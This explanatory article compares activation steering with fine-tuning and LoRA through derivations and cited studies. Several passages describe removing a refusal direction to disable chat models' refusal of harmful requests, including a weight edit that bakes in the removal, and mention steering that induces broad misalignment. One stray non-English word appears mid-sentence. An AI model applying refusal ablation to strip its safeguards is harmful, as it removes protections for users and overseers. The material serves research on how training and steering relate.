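# When changes to a language model's activations can stand in for training its weights

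## What would it mean for an activation change to stand in for training?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Each such computation is called a forward pass. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities from the input. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay the same from one input to the next.

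Developers who want a model to behave differently usually train it further, which changes its weights. They can also keep the weights and change what the model computes on a particular input, by adding a vector to its intermediate results or by putting worked examples in the prompt. Any change that leaves the stored weights as they were is a forward-pass intervention. It usually takes little compute, and removing it restores the original model exactly. It is much less clear whether it does the same thing as training, and for a long time few people checked. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, found that researchers mostly compare methods for altering intermediate results with one another or with prompting, and only to a limited extent with further training.

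### One token's path through a transformer block

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and sends it through a stack of blocks. For example, in "she sat on the river bank", an attention layer in the first block copies information from other tokens, such as "river", and adds the result to the vector for "bank". An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the vector for "bank" by itself and adds its own result. The next block does the same with different weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last block, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities.

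With x for the residual stream of one token, a block computes

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad y = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x')).$$

Norm is a rescaling step, and Attn also depends on the other tokens, which the notation hides. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, write out the MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big).$$

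Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the three matrices W are weights. An activation is a vector of numbers that the model computes at some layer for some token during a forward pass, so h, W_g h, W_u h and the output are all activations. Some layers also have a bias, a stored vector b, and compute Wh + b. Training sets both W and b. W multiplies the incoming activation, so its contribution varies with the input, while b adds the same vector every time.

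### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning is further gradient training of a pretrained model's weights on new data. Suppose a developer wants a more cautious model and has a set of questions with a safe and a risky option. One asks whether to put some savings into (A) a government bond or (B) a friend's start-up, and the desired answer is A. The model gives A a probability of 0.4. The loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired answer, is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out the gradient, which records for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. One training step moves all the weights a little way against the gradient:

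$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The probability of A rises a bit. Thousands of such steps on different questions make a fine-tuned model, and the new weights act on every later input, whether or not it has anything to do with money.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), introduced in *LoRA* (2021), is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + γBA in place of W, where γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows hold 65,536 in total. Their product BA has rank at most 8, so whatever the input, it can change the output along at most eight independent directions. LoRA still counts as training here because it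 changes the weights the model uses.

### Changing the activations

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations at a chosen layer to change its behavior. In an early version, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) froze a small GPT-2 model and used gradient descent to adjust a random vector until adding it made the model produce a chosen sentence. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers. So gradient training can produce a steering vector without changing the model's weights.

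In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors without optimization. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations while it continued another text. With a vector made the same way from the word "weddings", GPT-2-XL mentioned weddings in over 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without it. They likened their vectors to "virtual bias terms".

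A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs, each consisting of one multiple-choice question with two opposite answers attached. The general recipe is a difference of mean activations,

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x),$$

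where D⁺ holds prompts that show the behavior and D⁻ holds prompts that do not. The steered model then computes with h + αv in place of h, and α sets the strength. For the cautious model, D⁺ would hold the questions with the safe answer attached and D⁻ the same questions with the risky one.

Examples in the prompt are another forward-pass intervention. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow" without training on the task or any change to its weights. Improving at a task through examples in the prompt is called in-context learning (ICL). Hendel and colleagues then asked whether a single activation could represent the task. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and recorded the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. In a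 fresh run on "Corn →" with no examples, they replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the recorded one, which is called an activation task vector.

"Task vector" has two meanings in the literature. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, had already used it for a model's fine-tuned weights minus its pretrained weights. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they overload the term. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) still uses it for weights, while *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses it for activations. For the GPT-2 model that Subramani and colleagues steered, the weight version would have 117 million entries and the activation version 768. From here on, we call a difference of weights a "weight task vector".

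### Four levels of match

Researchers intervene on a model's activations during the forward pass to predict, imitate or undo the effects of training. Someone planning a fine-tuning run may steer the model first to see what is likely to happen. For a small job, this may save only a few minutes. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and under five minutes on one processor to make a vector. Computing a vector from mean activations also uses less memory, because it requires only forward passes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests whether a vector can imitate fine-tuning by producing the same broad misbehavior. It subtracts a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version on the same prompts, then adds the average difference during inference. Researchers trying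 to undo training usually target refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests, which interventions on activations can largely switch off.

These uses do not all need the same kind of agreement. An intervention that switches off refusal may only need to work on harmful requests, but a steered model used to predict side effects has to resemble the trained one on inputs that nobody thought to include in the training data. The four levels below are this reference's own way of distinguishing such claims, not a standard one.

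1. The two models give the same output on one input. The measurement is the difference between their output probabilities on that input.
2. They give the same outputs across the task's inputs. The measurement is the divergence between their output distributions on held-out questions, meaning questions from the same task that played no part in making either model.
3. They behave alike on inputs unlike the training data. The measurement is their behavior on unrelated questions.
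4. They still behave alike after further training, or after combination with other changes. The measurement is their behavior once both have gone through the same additional step.

Each level is usually harder to meet than the one before it, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the earlier ones. For example, two models can give the same answers to unrelated questions because neither change affected those answers.

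Now suppose we make two copies of the same base model more cautious. We fine-tune one until it picks safe options and give the other a steering vector for the same purpose. On the question about the savings, both now give the bond a probability of 0.9. This is a match at level 1, which is easy to get. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, by Adila and Cooper, describes how to get an exact match by running the fine-tuned model, recording its activations, and overwriting the base model's activations with them. The outputs then agree by construction. This method requires a finished fine-tuned model and a new set of vectors for every input, so it is useful for analysis but doesn't save any training.

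Level 2 is where a fixed vector can run into trouble. Suppose that the fine-tuned weights push toward caution in proportion to how much is at stake. The steering vector adds the same push every time. If its strength is right for a question about life savings, it will be too strong for a question about a one-dollar raffle ticket, and the steered copy will turn down the ticket while the trained copy buys it. The standard measurement for such gaps is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

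$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the trained and the steered copy give to token t. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Adila and Cooper used it to compare steered models with fine-tuned ones. When they replaced the exact activation differences with the best linear function of the base model's activations, the match went from perfect to about as good as an existing trained steering method, or somewhat worse.

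Many papers report accuracy instead, which is a weaker test. If the trained copy gives the safe option a probability of 0.9 and the steered copy gives it 0.6, both choose it and their accuracy is the same, but the divergence is about 0.23. Two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly may also disagree on as many as 20 of them. The headline result of Adila and colleagues is that their steering method's accuracy comes within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning's on average. This does not show how closely the two sets of answers agree.

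For level 3, one would ask both cautious copies about something else, such as how they would describe themselves. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this experiment in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently safe or consistently risky options, which were not labeled as such, using either LoRA or a single trained steering vector. Then they tested whether the model could identify itself as safe or risky, a question that was not in the training data. The vector did as well as LoRA or better.

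Panickssery and colleagues got a different result with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions gave high accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind, but the change did not carry over to open-ended answers. The steering vector's effect did carry over, which made it better than the training by the usual standards but a failure as a stand-in for it. Anyone who used the vector to predict the fine-tuned model's open-ended answers would have predicted sycophancy that the model did not show.

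Level 4 has received the least attention. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed the direction associated with refusal from the activations of five chat models, and wrote the change into the weights so that it would be in place during later training. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 0.90 to 0.06. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, about 0.1% of which was refusals, the rate rose to 0.61. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, on other data, it was 0.07. A full level 4 test also needs a trained twin, which is a copy of each model fine-tuned down to the same 0.06 and then given the same later training. If refusal came back faster in one than in the other, the two would differ in a way that their matching refusal rates didn't show.

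Adding an activation change to a model already fine-tuned for the same behavior can show how the change differs from fine-tuning, without further training. Panickssery and colleagues found that their refusal vector made the original chat model refuse more, but lowered the refusal score when they added it to a model already fine-tuned to refuse.

Perfect agreement would be an unfair standard at any of these levels, because different training methods don't produce identical models either. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) finds that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. A steered model should therefore need to match a trained model only about as closely as a second training run would.

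## Which activation changes are exactly weight changes?

Some activation changes are algebraically equivalent to a weight change, so they give the same outputs on every possible input. No experiment is needed to show that they meet the first three levels of match. The simplest example is adding a constant vector after a linear layer.

### Adding a vector at every token

A linear layer computes Wx + b. Adding a steering vector v to its output gives

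$$(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v),$$

which is the same layer with a new bias. This holds for any x and for a v of any size, whereas the match that Adila and colleagues derive between weight updates and activation shifts in gated MLPs holds only to first order. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use the identity to write several methods in one formula. A change of ΔW in a layer's matrix and Δb in its bias shifts the output by ΔWx + Δb. Fine-tuning the layer can change both terms, while LoRA in its usual form changes only ΔW and a steering vector changes only Δb.

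Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used the identity on a working model. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and an output matrix maps their results into the residual stream. Li and colleagues picked the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to each. After the output matrix, these additions come to one constant vector per layer, so they could store it as a bias:

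$$b_{\text{new}} = \alpha \sum_h Q_h\, \sigma_h \theta_h.$$

Here θ_h is the "truthful" direction for head h, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, Q_h is the head's share of the output matrix, and α sets the strength. They released a Llama 2 7B chat model with this edit built in, so the model needs no steering code. The original Llama 2 has no bias at this point, but adding one is easy.

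Whether a bias can exactly replace a steering vector can depend on where the bias is added. Most steering vectors are added to the residual stream after a whole block. In the block described earlier, y = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′)), so adding v to y is the same as adding v to the MLP's output bias. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, point out that a trained bias is usually added before the addition to the stream and a steering vector after it, so gradients flow differently. They are right about a bias on the attention output, because that shift also passes through the same block's MLP. For a bias on the MLP output, the结果 depends on the architecture. Llama adds the MLP's output to the stream unchanged, so the two placements have identical effects and gradients. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the models in Wu and colleagues' experiments, first normalize the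 MLP's output. This rescales a constant vector added before the normalization by different amounts on different inputs, so an exact copy needs a bias after the normalization.

The identity also requires steering at every token, which many methods don't do. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only at positions after the prompt, and Turner and colleagues add theirs at a chosen position in the text. In one set of tests, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* steers only the prompt and the next three decoding steps. A bias would also act on the skipped positions, and the difference would spread to later tokens through attention.

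In some of these cases, no weight change gives an exact match. For example, a method might steer only after the prompt. In the text "The bank raised its rates", steering would then start at "raised" if the prompt ends at "bank", but at "its" if the prompt ends at "raised". A model with fixed weights computes the same activations in both cases because the tokens are the same, whereas steering makes the activations differ.

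Chat models partly avoid this problem, because special tokens mark where the answer begins. Suppose there were a direction a such that the input x to some linear layer satisfied a·x = 1 on every answer token and a·x = 0 on every prompt token. Adding vaᵀ to the layer's weight matrix W would then add v(a·x) to its output, which is v on answer tokens and zero on prompt tokens. Real activations are unlikely to separate so neatly, and even if they did, this would be a change to W, which a bias can't replace. Prompts and prefixes also shift activations by amounts that vary from token to token, so writing one as a weight change also requires changing more than a bias.

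Lastly, the steering strength α has to be the same for every input. An operator who steers only some users' requests, or changes α between requests, is in effect switching between models with different weights.

### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a vector, an intervention can remove one. If v has length 1, the part of an activation x that lies along v is v(v·x), and subtracting it leaves

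$$x - v(v \cdot x) = (I - vv^\top)x.$$

For v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), v·x is 3. The intervention subtracts (1.8, 2.4) from x and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to v. For x = (10, 0), it subtracts twice as much, so a fixed bias can't reproduce the intervention.

A change to the matrices can. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, remove a direction from the residual stream at every layer and every token. They show that the following edit has the same effect. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with

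$$W' = (I - vv^\top)W,$$

and treat any output biases the same way. The matrices that write to the stream are the token embedding, the position embedding if the model has one, and the output matrices of the attention layers and MLPs.

This works because the stream stays the same in both models after every layer. The edited embedding starts the stream with no component along v, just as the intervention does. The first attention layer therefore reads the same input in both models and computes the same result up to its output matrix. In the original model, the layer adds this result to the stream, and the intervention then removes v from the sum. In the edited model, the new output matrix writes the result with v already removed. The two streams agree because removing v from a sum is the same as removing it from each term. The same argument applies to the MLP and every later layer.

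The argument fails if the edit covers only some of the matrices. Adila and colleagues observe that steering after a block acts on the sum x + F(x), where F(x) is what the block adds, while fine-tuning the block's weights changes only F(x). If we edited only one block's output matrices, v could still arrive through x. For the same reason, a weight change generally can't exactly reproduce the removal of v at a single layer. The earlier blocks need to read a stream that contains v and the later ones a stream without it, but the path that carries x past a block has no weights to edit. The extra normalization in Gemma 2 causes a separate problem, because it rescales the result of each output matrix.

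Engineers also use this algebra for purposes other than changing a model's behavior. Some transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of an activation's entries from each entry before rescaling. For an activation with D entries, this subtraction is multiplication by I − 11ᵀ/D, where 1 is the vector of all ones. It removes the direction v = (1, …, 1)/√D. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) multiply this matrix into the embedding and output matrices, which lets them drop the subtraction from LayerNorm without changing the model's output. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives an exact replacement of the same kind for a LayerNorm that directly follows a linear layer.

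These identities hold while the weights stay fixed, so they do not settle level 4. Suppose we remove the refusal direction v from two copies of a model, using an intervention on the activations in one and a weight edit in the other. At first the copies give identical outputs. We then fine-tune both on data that includes some refusals, keeping the intervention on in the first copy. Training cannot put v back into that copy's stream, because the intervention removes it every time. In the edited copy, training can change the output matrices so that they write v again. Glass and colleagues tested only weight edits and found that refusal returned after fine-tuning. This need not happen, at least not by this route, in a model where the intervention stays on.

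### The same direction at different sizes

The simplest change to a weight matrix is a rank-one update, which adds the matrix uaᵀ for two vectors u and a. The layer's output then shifts by

$$(ua^\top)x = u(a \cdot x).$$

The shift always points along u or directly against it, but its size depends on the input. If a = (1, 1), the shift is 2u for x = (2, 0) and 3u for x = (0, 3). A steering vector equal to u gives a shift of u both times. A steering vector of 2.5u reduces the error to 0.5u on each of these inputs, but it is 2.5u too large on x = (1, −1), where the update does nothing. It also points the wrong way on x = (−2, 0), where the update's shift is −2u.

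A single steering vector matches a rank-one update exactly only if a·x is the same for every input. The cautious model example doesn't meet this condition, because a·x would measure how much is at stake, which differs between the life savings and the raffle ticket. LoRA with rank r adds up r rank-one updates, and the size of each one's shift depends on x.

If the strength is the problem, one remedy is to compute it from the activation. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replace h with

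$$h + (c \cdot h + c_0)\,d,$$

where d is an ordinary steering direction, and training sets the vector c and the number c₀. With c = 0 this is steering at a fixed strength. With other values it has the form of a rank-one update plus a bias. In one example, they used the same directions throughout an answer to make one field more positive and another more negative, which no fixed strength can do. Across eleven tasks, their method had higher average accuracy than fixed-strength steering on all four models they tried, and it matched or exceeded LoRA when each method had only ten training completions per task. The fixed-strength version had to use one strength for all layers, however, so part of the gain may come from setting each layer separately. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* makes the same point with a toy classification task in which adding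 a fixed vector is not enough, and a vector that depends linearly on the activation does better.

Hsu and colleagues' intervention still isn't a weight change in a standard transformer, because it acts on the whole residual stream, including the part that passes around the block. If it acted only on the output of one linear layer, we could multiply it into that layer's matrix and bias. We can also convert a steering vector into rank-one edits of individual heads and neurons, but these edits no longer add the same vector on every input.

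### Why attention updates differ

An attention layer has four weight matrices, and whether the activation shift keeps a fixed direction depends on which of them is updated. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, proves this for linear attention, which omits the softmax step.

For each token, the query matrix W_q computes a query q_i = W_q x_i and the key matrix W_k computes a key k_j = W_k x_j. The score s_ij = q_i·k_j determines how much token i takes from token j. The value matrix W_v determines what it takes, and the output matrix W_o maps the total into the residual stream:

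$$o_i = W_o \sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, W_v x_j.$$

Adding uaᵀ to each of the four matrices in turn, and subtracting the original output, gives these shifts:

| Matrix updated | Shift in the output for token i | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $u\,\big(a \cdot \sum_j s_{ij} W_v x_j\big)$ | always u |
| Value | $W_o u \sum_j s_{ij}\,(a \cdot x_j)$ | always W_o u |
| Query | $(a \cdot x_i)\, W_o W_v \sum_j (u \cdot k_j)\, x_j$ | depends on the context |
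| Key | $(q_i \cdot u)\, W_o W_v \sum_j (a \cdot x_j)\, x_j$ | depends on the context |

When the update is to the output or value matrix, the shift is a fixed vector multiplied by a single number that depends on the context. When the update is to the query or key matrix, it changes how much token i takes from each of the other tokens, so the shift is a mixture of those tokens' vectors.

A small example shows how much this can change the shift's direction. Suppose that only one earlier token contributes, that W_oW_v and W_k leave vectors unchanged, that the query matrix is updated with u = (1, 1), and that a·x_i = 1. If the earlier token is (2, 0), the shift is 2 × (2, 0) = (4, 0). If it is (0, 3), the shift is 3 × (0, 3) = (0, 9). These shifts are at right angles, so no single steering direction can reproduce both. How closely a query or key update resembles steering therefore depends on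 the inputs, as the workshop paper also concludes.

Its experiments agree with the algebra. Value and output updates produced shifts in exactly one direction. Query and key updates produced more varied shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behavior. When all four matrices were trainable, the combined effect was not the sum of the two pairs' separate effects. This is because the scores multiply the values in the formula for o_i, so changing both creates an extra term that neither change produces alone. Even a value or output update differs from a steering vector, because the size of the shift varies although its direction is fixed.

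In ordinary attention, a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With one head, the result for value and output updates still holds, since neither changes the scores. With several heads, it holds only for the output matrix. Each head weights the tokens differently and passes through its own part of W_o, so a rank-one value update that covers several heads can mix several directions in varying proportions. This follows from the multi-head formula in *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026). *MetaSteer* also covers rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. With these embeddings, a query or key update also has different effects at different distances between tokens.

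Jafari and colleagues present low-rank updates to all four attention matrices as a steering method, but these are weight changes in the sense used here. They compared the average shift for each target concept with an ordinary steering vector for it, and found close agreement for some concepts and little for others. They note that low agreement doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

The linear setting simplifies steering as well. In a full model, a vector added to the stream also changes the queries and keys in the next attention layer. Leaving normalization and position rotations aside, adding v to every token changes the score between tokens i and j to

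$$(q_i + W_q v) \cdot (k_j + W_k v) = q_i \cdot k_j + W_q v \cdot k_j + (\text{terms without } j).$$

Adding the same amount to all the scores for token i doesn't change the softmax, so only W_qv·k_j has an effect. It moves attention toward tokens whose keys point along W_qv. A fixed vector at one layer can therefore have effects at the next that depend on the context. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik) argues that these shifts in attention are a main reason steering damages reasoning and retrieval.

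### How much can biases do?

The last point raises the possibility that biases alone are enough. For some networks they are. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, study a network with one hidden layer,

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} A_i\, \phi(B_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

in which they draw all the weights A and B at random, freeze them, and choose only the biases b. Their theorem concerns any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, any error ε > 0 and any failure probability δ. It states that for some width m, with probability 1 − δ, there are biases that bring the network within ε of the function on the whole set. The function φ has to be continuous and exactly zero below some threshold. The standard example is ReLU, which outputs max(0, z).

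The proof starts from a small, fully trained network that approximates the target function. A random layer that is wide enough will almost certainly contain, for each unit of the small network, a unit with nearly the same weights. We can give these matching units the biases from the small network, and give every other unit a bias so negative that it outputs zero for every input in the set. The matching units then form a close copy of the small network.

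This works because the biases come before a nonlinear function. With a bias of −2, a ReLU unit's output falls from 3 to 1 when its input is 3, from 1 to 0 when its input is 1, and not at all when its input is −1. So a constant shift before the ReLU becomes a varying one after it. But a bias added to a language model's final scores for the next token shifts them by the same amount in every context. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) trains one such vector and adds it at every step. The vector changes formatting, verbosity and when the model stops, but it can't adapt reasoning that depends on the context, where LoRA remains stronger.

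We can still conclude little about a single steering vector from the theorem, because it allows the layer to be as wide as the function requires. Williams and colleagues describe the widths in their proof as "exceedingly massive", orders of magnitude above what their experiments needed. In one experiment, they gave a network 32,000 hidden units with fixed random weights and trained separate biases for seven image classification tasks. On most of the tasks, it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, with 32,000 trained parameters per task instead of about 25 million. The result is impressive, but the layer was wide for the task of classifying small grayscale images.

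A pretrained language model has a fixed size, whatever the task. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries in its residual stream and 14,336 hidden units in each MLP. A vector added to the stream shifts the inputs to all 14,336 units at once, through weights that training has already set, so it can't switch off chosen units individually. The vector also stays in the stream and affects later layers. The activation function in Llama models gets close to zero for very negative inputs but doesn't stay at exactly zero, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover these models. The theorem also doesn't establish whether gradient training would find the right biases.

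Even a network that meets the conditions could fail at level 4. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training input receives no gradient. If someone later trained all the weights on the same inputs, only the active units would update at first. A network that reached the same function by ordinary training might have many more active units.

Training more vectors gets closer to full training. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on math problems to train one vector per layer in each of four Qwen and Llama models. In these architectures, the vectors are exactly MLP output biases. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 such vectors, with 131,072 numbers in total. Training them raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% for full fine-tuning and 74% for LoRA.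 On the instruction-tuned version, the vectors and full fine-tuning both reached 87%. On a Qwen model specialized in math, the vectors reached 80%, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning and 85% for LoRA. Sinii and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to LoRA's finer control over what enters the residual stream. This is consistent with the algebra, since LoRA can vary the shift with the input at the layer where it acts. These results compare only accuracy, so they don't establish a match at level 2.

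## When does a small weight update equal an activation shift?

Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights on both sides of a block's nonlinear functions, so the exact identities for biases and output matrices do not cover the whole update. If the changes are small, calculus gives an approximate match. Adila and colleagues derive this approximation for the gated MLP and use it to decide where in a block steering can best imitate fine-tuning.

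### A gated MLP to first order

It helps to name the MLP's intermediate activations:

$$a_g = W_g h, \qquad a_u = W_u h, \qquad m = \phi(a_g) \odot a_u, \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_d m.$$

Suppose we steer the MLP's input by replacing h with h + Δh. Then a_g changes by W_gΔh and a_u by W_uΔh. To first order, which means dropping every product of two small changes, the output changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} \approx W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (W_g \Delta h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (W_u \Delta h)\big],$$

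where φ′ is the slope of φ. Fine-tuning the MLP leaves h as it was and changes the three matrices, which gives

$$\Delta_{\text{FT}} \approx (\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\big[\phi'(a_g) \odot a_u \odot (\Delta W_g\, h) + \phi(a_g) \odot (\Delta W_u\, h)\big].$$

The bracketed expressions in the two formulas have the same form, and they are equal when W_gΔh = (ΔW_g)h and W_uΔh = (ΔW_u)h. The term (ΔW_d)m, which comes from the change to the last matrix, has no counterpart in the steering formula.

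Suppose an MLP has one hidden unit, φ is ReLU, and h, W_g, W_u and W_d are 1, 1, 2 and 3. Then m is 2 and the output is 6. Adding 0.1 to h raises the output to 7.26, where the formula predicts 7.2. Adding 0.2 raises it to 8.64, where the formula predicts 8.4, so doubling the shift quadruples the error. Raising W_g by 0.1 and W_u by 0.2 while keeping h at 1 also gives an output of 7.26, so this weight update equals a shift of 0.1. When h is 2, however, the same update equals a shift of 0.2, so the activation shift that matches the weight update depends on the input.

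In a real model, one shift usually can't meet both conditions. A Llama 3.1 8B MLP has 14,336 hidden units, so the conditions amount to 28,672 equations for the 4,096 entries of Δh. Steering can succeed without meeting them, because only the 4,096 entries of the output have to match. Adila and Cooper therefore write the steering formula as A(h)Δh, where A(h) is a square matrix that depends on the input, and ask whether A(h) can produce (ΔW_d)m. They expect that it generally can't, because it would have to do so for every token.

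If we can choose a new shift for each token, steering before the MLP can account for this term whenever A(h) is invertible, because for any output change we want, some Δh produces it. Adila and colleagues' conclusion that such steering cannot account for the term is therefore too strong in this case. However, A(h) may shrink some directions so much that Δh has to be large, and then the first-order formula no longer holds.

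### Steering after the MLP and after the block

Adding a vector δ to the MLP's output avoids this difficulty, because W_d has already acted. Setting δ = (ΔW_d)m supplies the missing term, and an unrestricted δ can reproduce the rest of the MLP's update as well, however large it is. The ideal choice is what Adila and colleagues call the oracle,

$$\delta_{\text{oracle}} = h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}},$$

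which is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's at the same point on the same input. Adding it amounts to the overwriting procedure described earlier. This allows a comparison of steering locations that doesn't depend on how well anyone has trained the vectors.

In a follow-up post, *pre MLP steering*, Adila made such a comparison with fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on Winogrande, a benchmark in which the model fills a blank with one of two options. Adila added the oracle at one layer at a time and measured whether the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model fell. When the oracle was added before the MLP, the divergence on the answer tokens fell at many layers of Llama, especially the middle ones. In Gemma, there was almost no effect at any layer after the first. Adding the oracle after the MLP restored the effect in Gemma, so something inside its MLPs blocks the signal.

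The cause of Gemma's weak response remains unknown. The first-order formula would predict a weak response if Gemma's activation function made the factors φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u and φ(a_g) very small, but these factors have similar sizes in both models.

A practical method can't use the oracle and has to compute δ from something the base model provides. ReFT (representation fine-tuning), one of the best-known trained steering methods, uses a low-rank linear function. Adila and Cooper analyze a version that reads the MLP's output y and adds Rᵀ(Cy + b − Ry), where R has r rows at right angles to one another, and training sets R, C and b. Since y = W_d m, the addition equals

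$$(R^\top C - R^\top R)\,W_d\, m + R^\top b.$$

The first part has the form (ΔW_d)m, where ΔW_d has rank at most r, and the second part is a bias. So this version can reproduce a change to W_d if the change is low-rank and fits the form. It can reproduce changes to W_g and W_u only to the extent that their effects are roughly linear in y.

Fine-tuning usually changes the attention layer too. Part of that change reaches the block's output without passing through the MLP, so an adapter (a small trained module that computes δ) can't respond to it directly if it reads only the MLP's output. This is why Adila and colleagues place their adapter after the whole block, where it reads the sum of the MLP's output and the stream that went around the MLP. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the MLP outputs zero for every input, so an adapter that reads only this output can add nothing but a constant,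 while an adapter after the block can still respond to the attention layer's output.

They support the choice with a measurement in a Llama model, where the MLP's output vector was 40–70% as long as the block's. They infer from this that steering after the MLP covers at most 70% of what fine-tuning changes. The inference is shaky because the ratio compares whole activations and doesn't measure how much of the *difference* between two models passes through the MLP.

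The argument also concerns only what the adapter reads. In a Llama model, as noted earlier, a fixed vector has the same effect whether it is added after the MLP or after the block. An adapter after the block reads the sum of the stream and the MLP's output, which can lose information. For example, if along some direction the stream contributes 3 and the MLP contributes 1 for one input, and the values are swapped for another, the adapter receives 4 both times. An adapter after the MLP receives 1 and then 3, so it can distinguish the inputs. Adila and colleagues prove that a linear adapter after the block can exactly reproduce a linear one after the MLP if the stream and MLP contributions occupy separate subspaces. If the subspaces overlap, it may only approximate it.

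### Functions that only one method can express

Steering and fine-tuning can also differ in which functions they are able to produce, however long we train. To show this, Adila and colleagues use a model with a two-dimensional output. Its input x and the nonlinear feature F(x) = ReLU(x) both lie on the first axis:

$$x \mapsto \big(x + F(x),\; 0\big).$$

Fine-tuning the weights that act on F, while x passes around them unchanged, can produce

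$$x \mapsto \big(x + \alpha_1 F(x),\; \alpha_2 F(x)\big).$$

A linear adapter after the block sees only the sum x + F(x), so it can produce

$$x \mapsto \big(\beta_1 (x + F(x)),\; \beta_2 (x + F(x))\big).$$

At the inputs 1 and −1, F is 1 and 0, respectively. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, the fine-tuned model outputs (2, 1) and (−1, 0). To match the second coordinates, the adapter would need 2β₂ = 1 and −β₂ = 0, but no β₂ satisfies both. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the steered model outputs (2, 2) and (−1, −1). Fine-tuning can't produce the output (−1, −1) at x = −1, because its second coordinate, α₂F(x), is zero there for every α₂.

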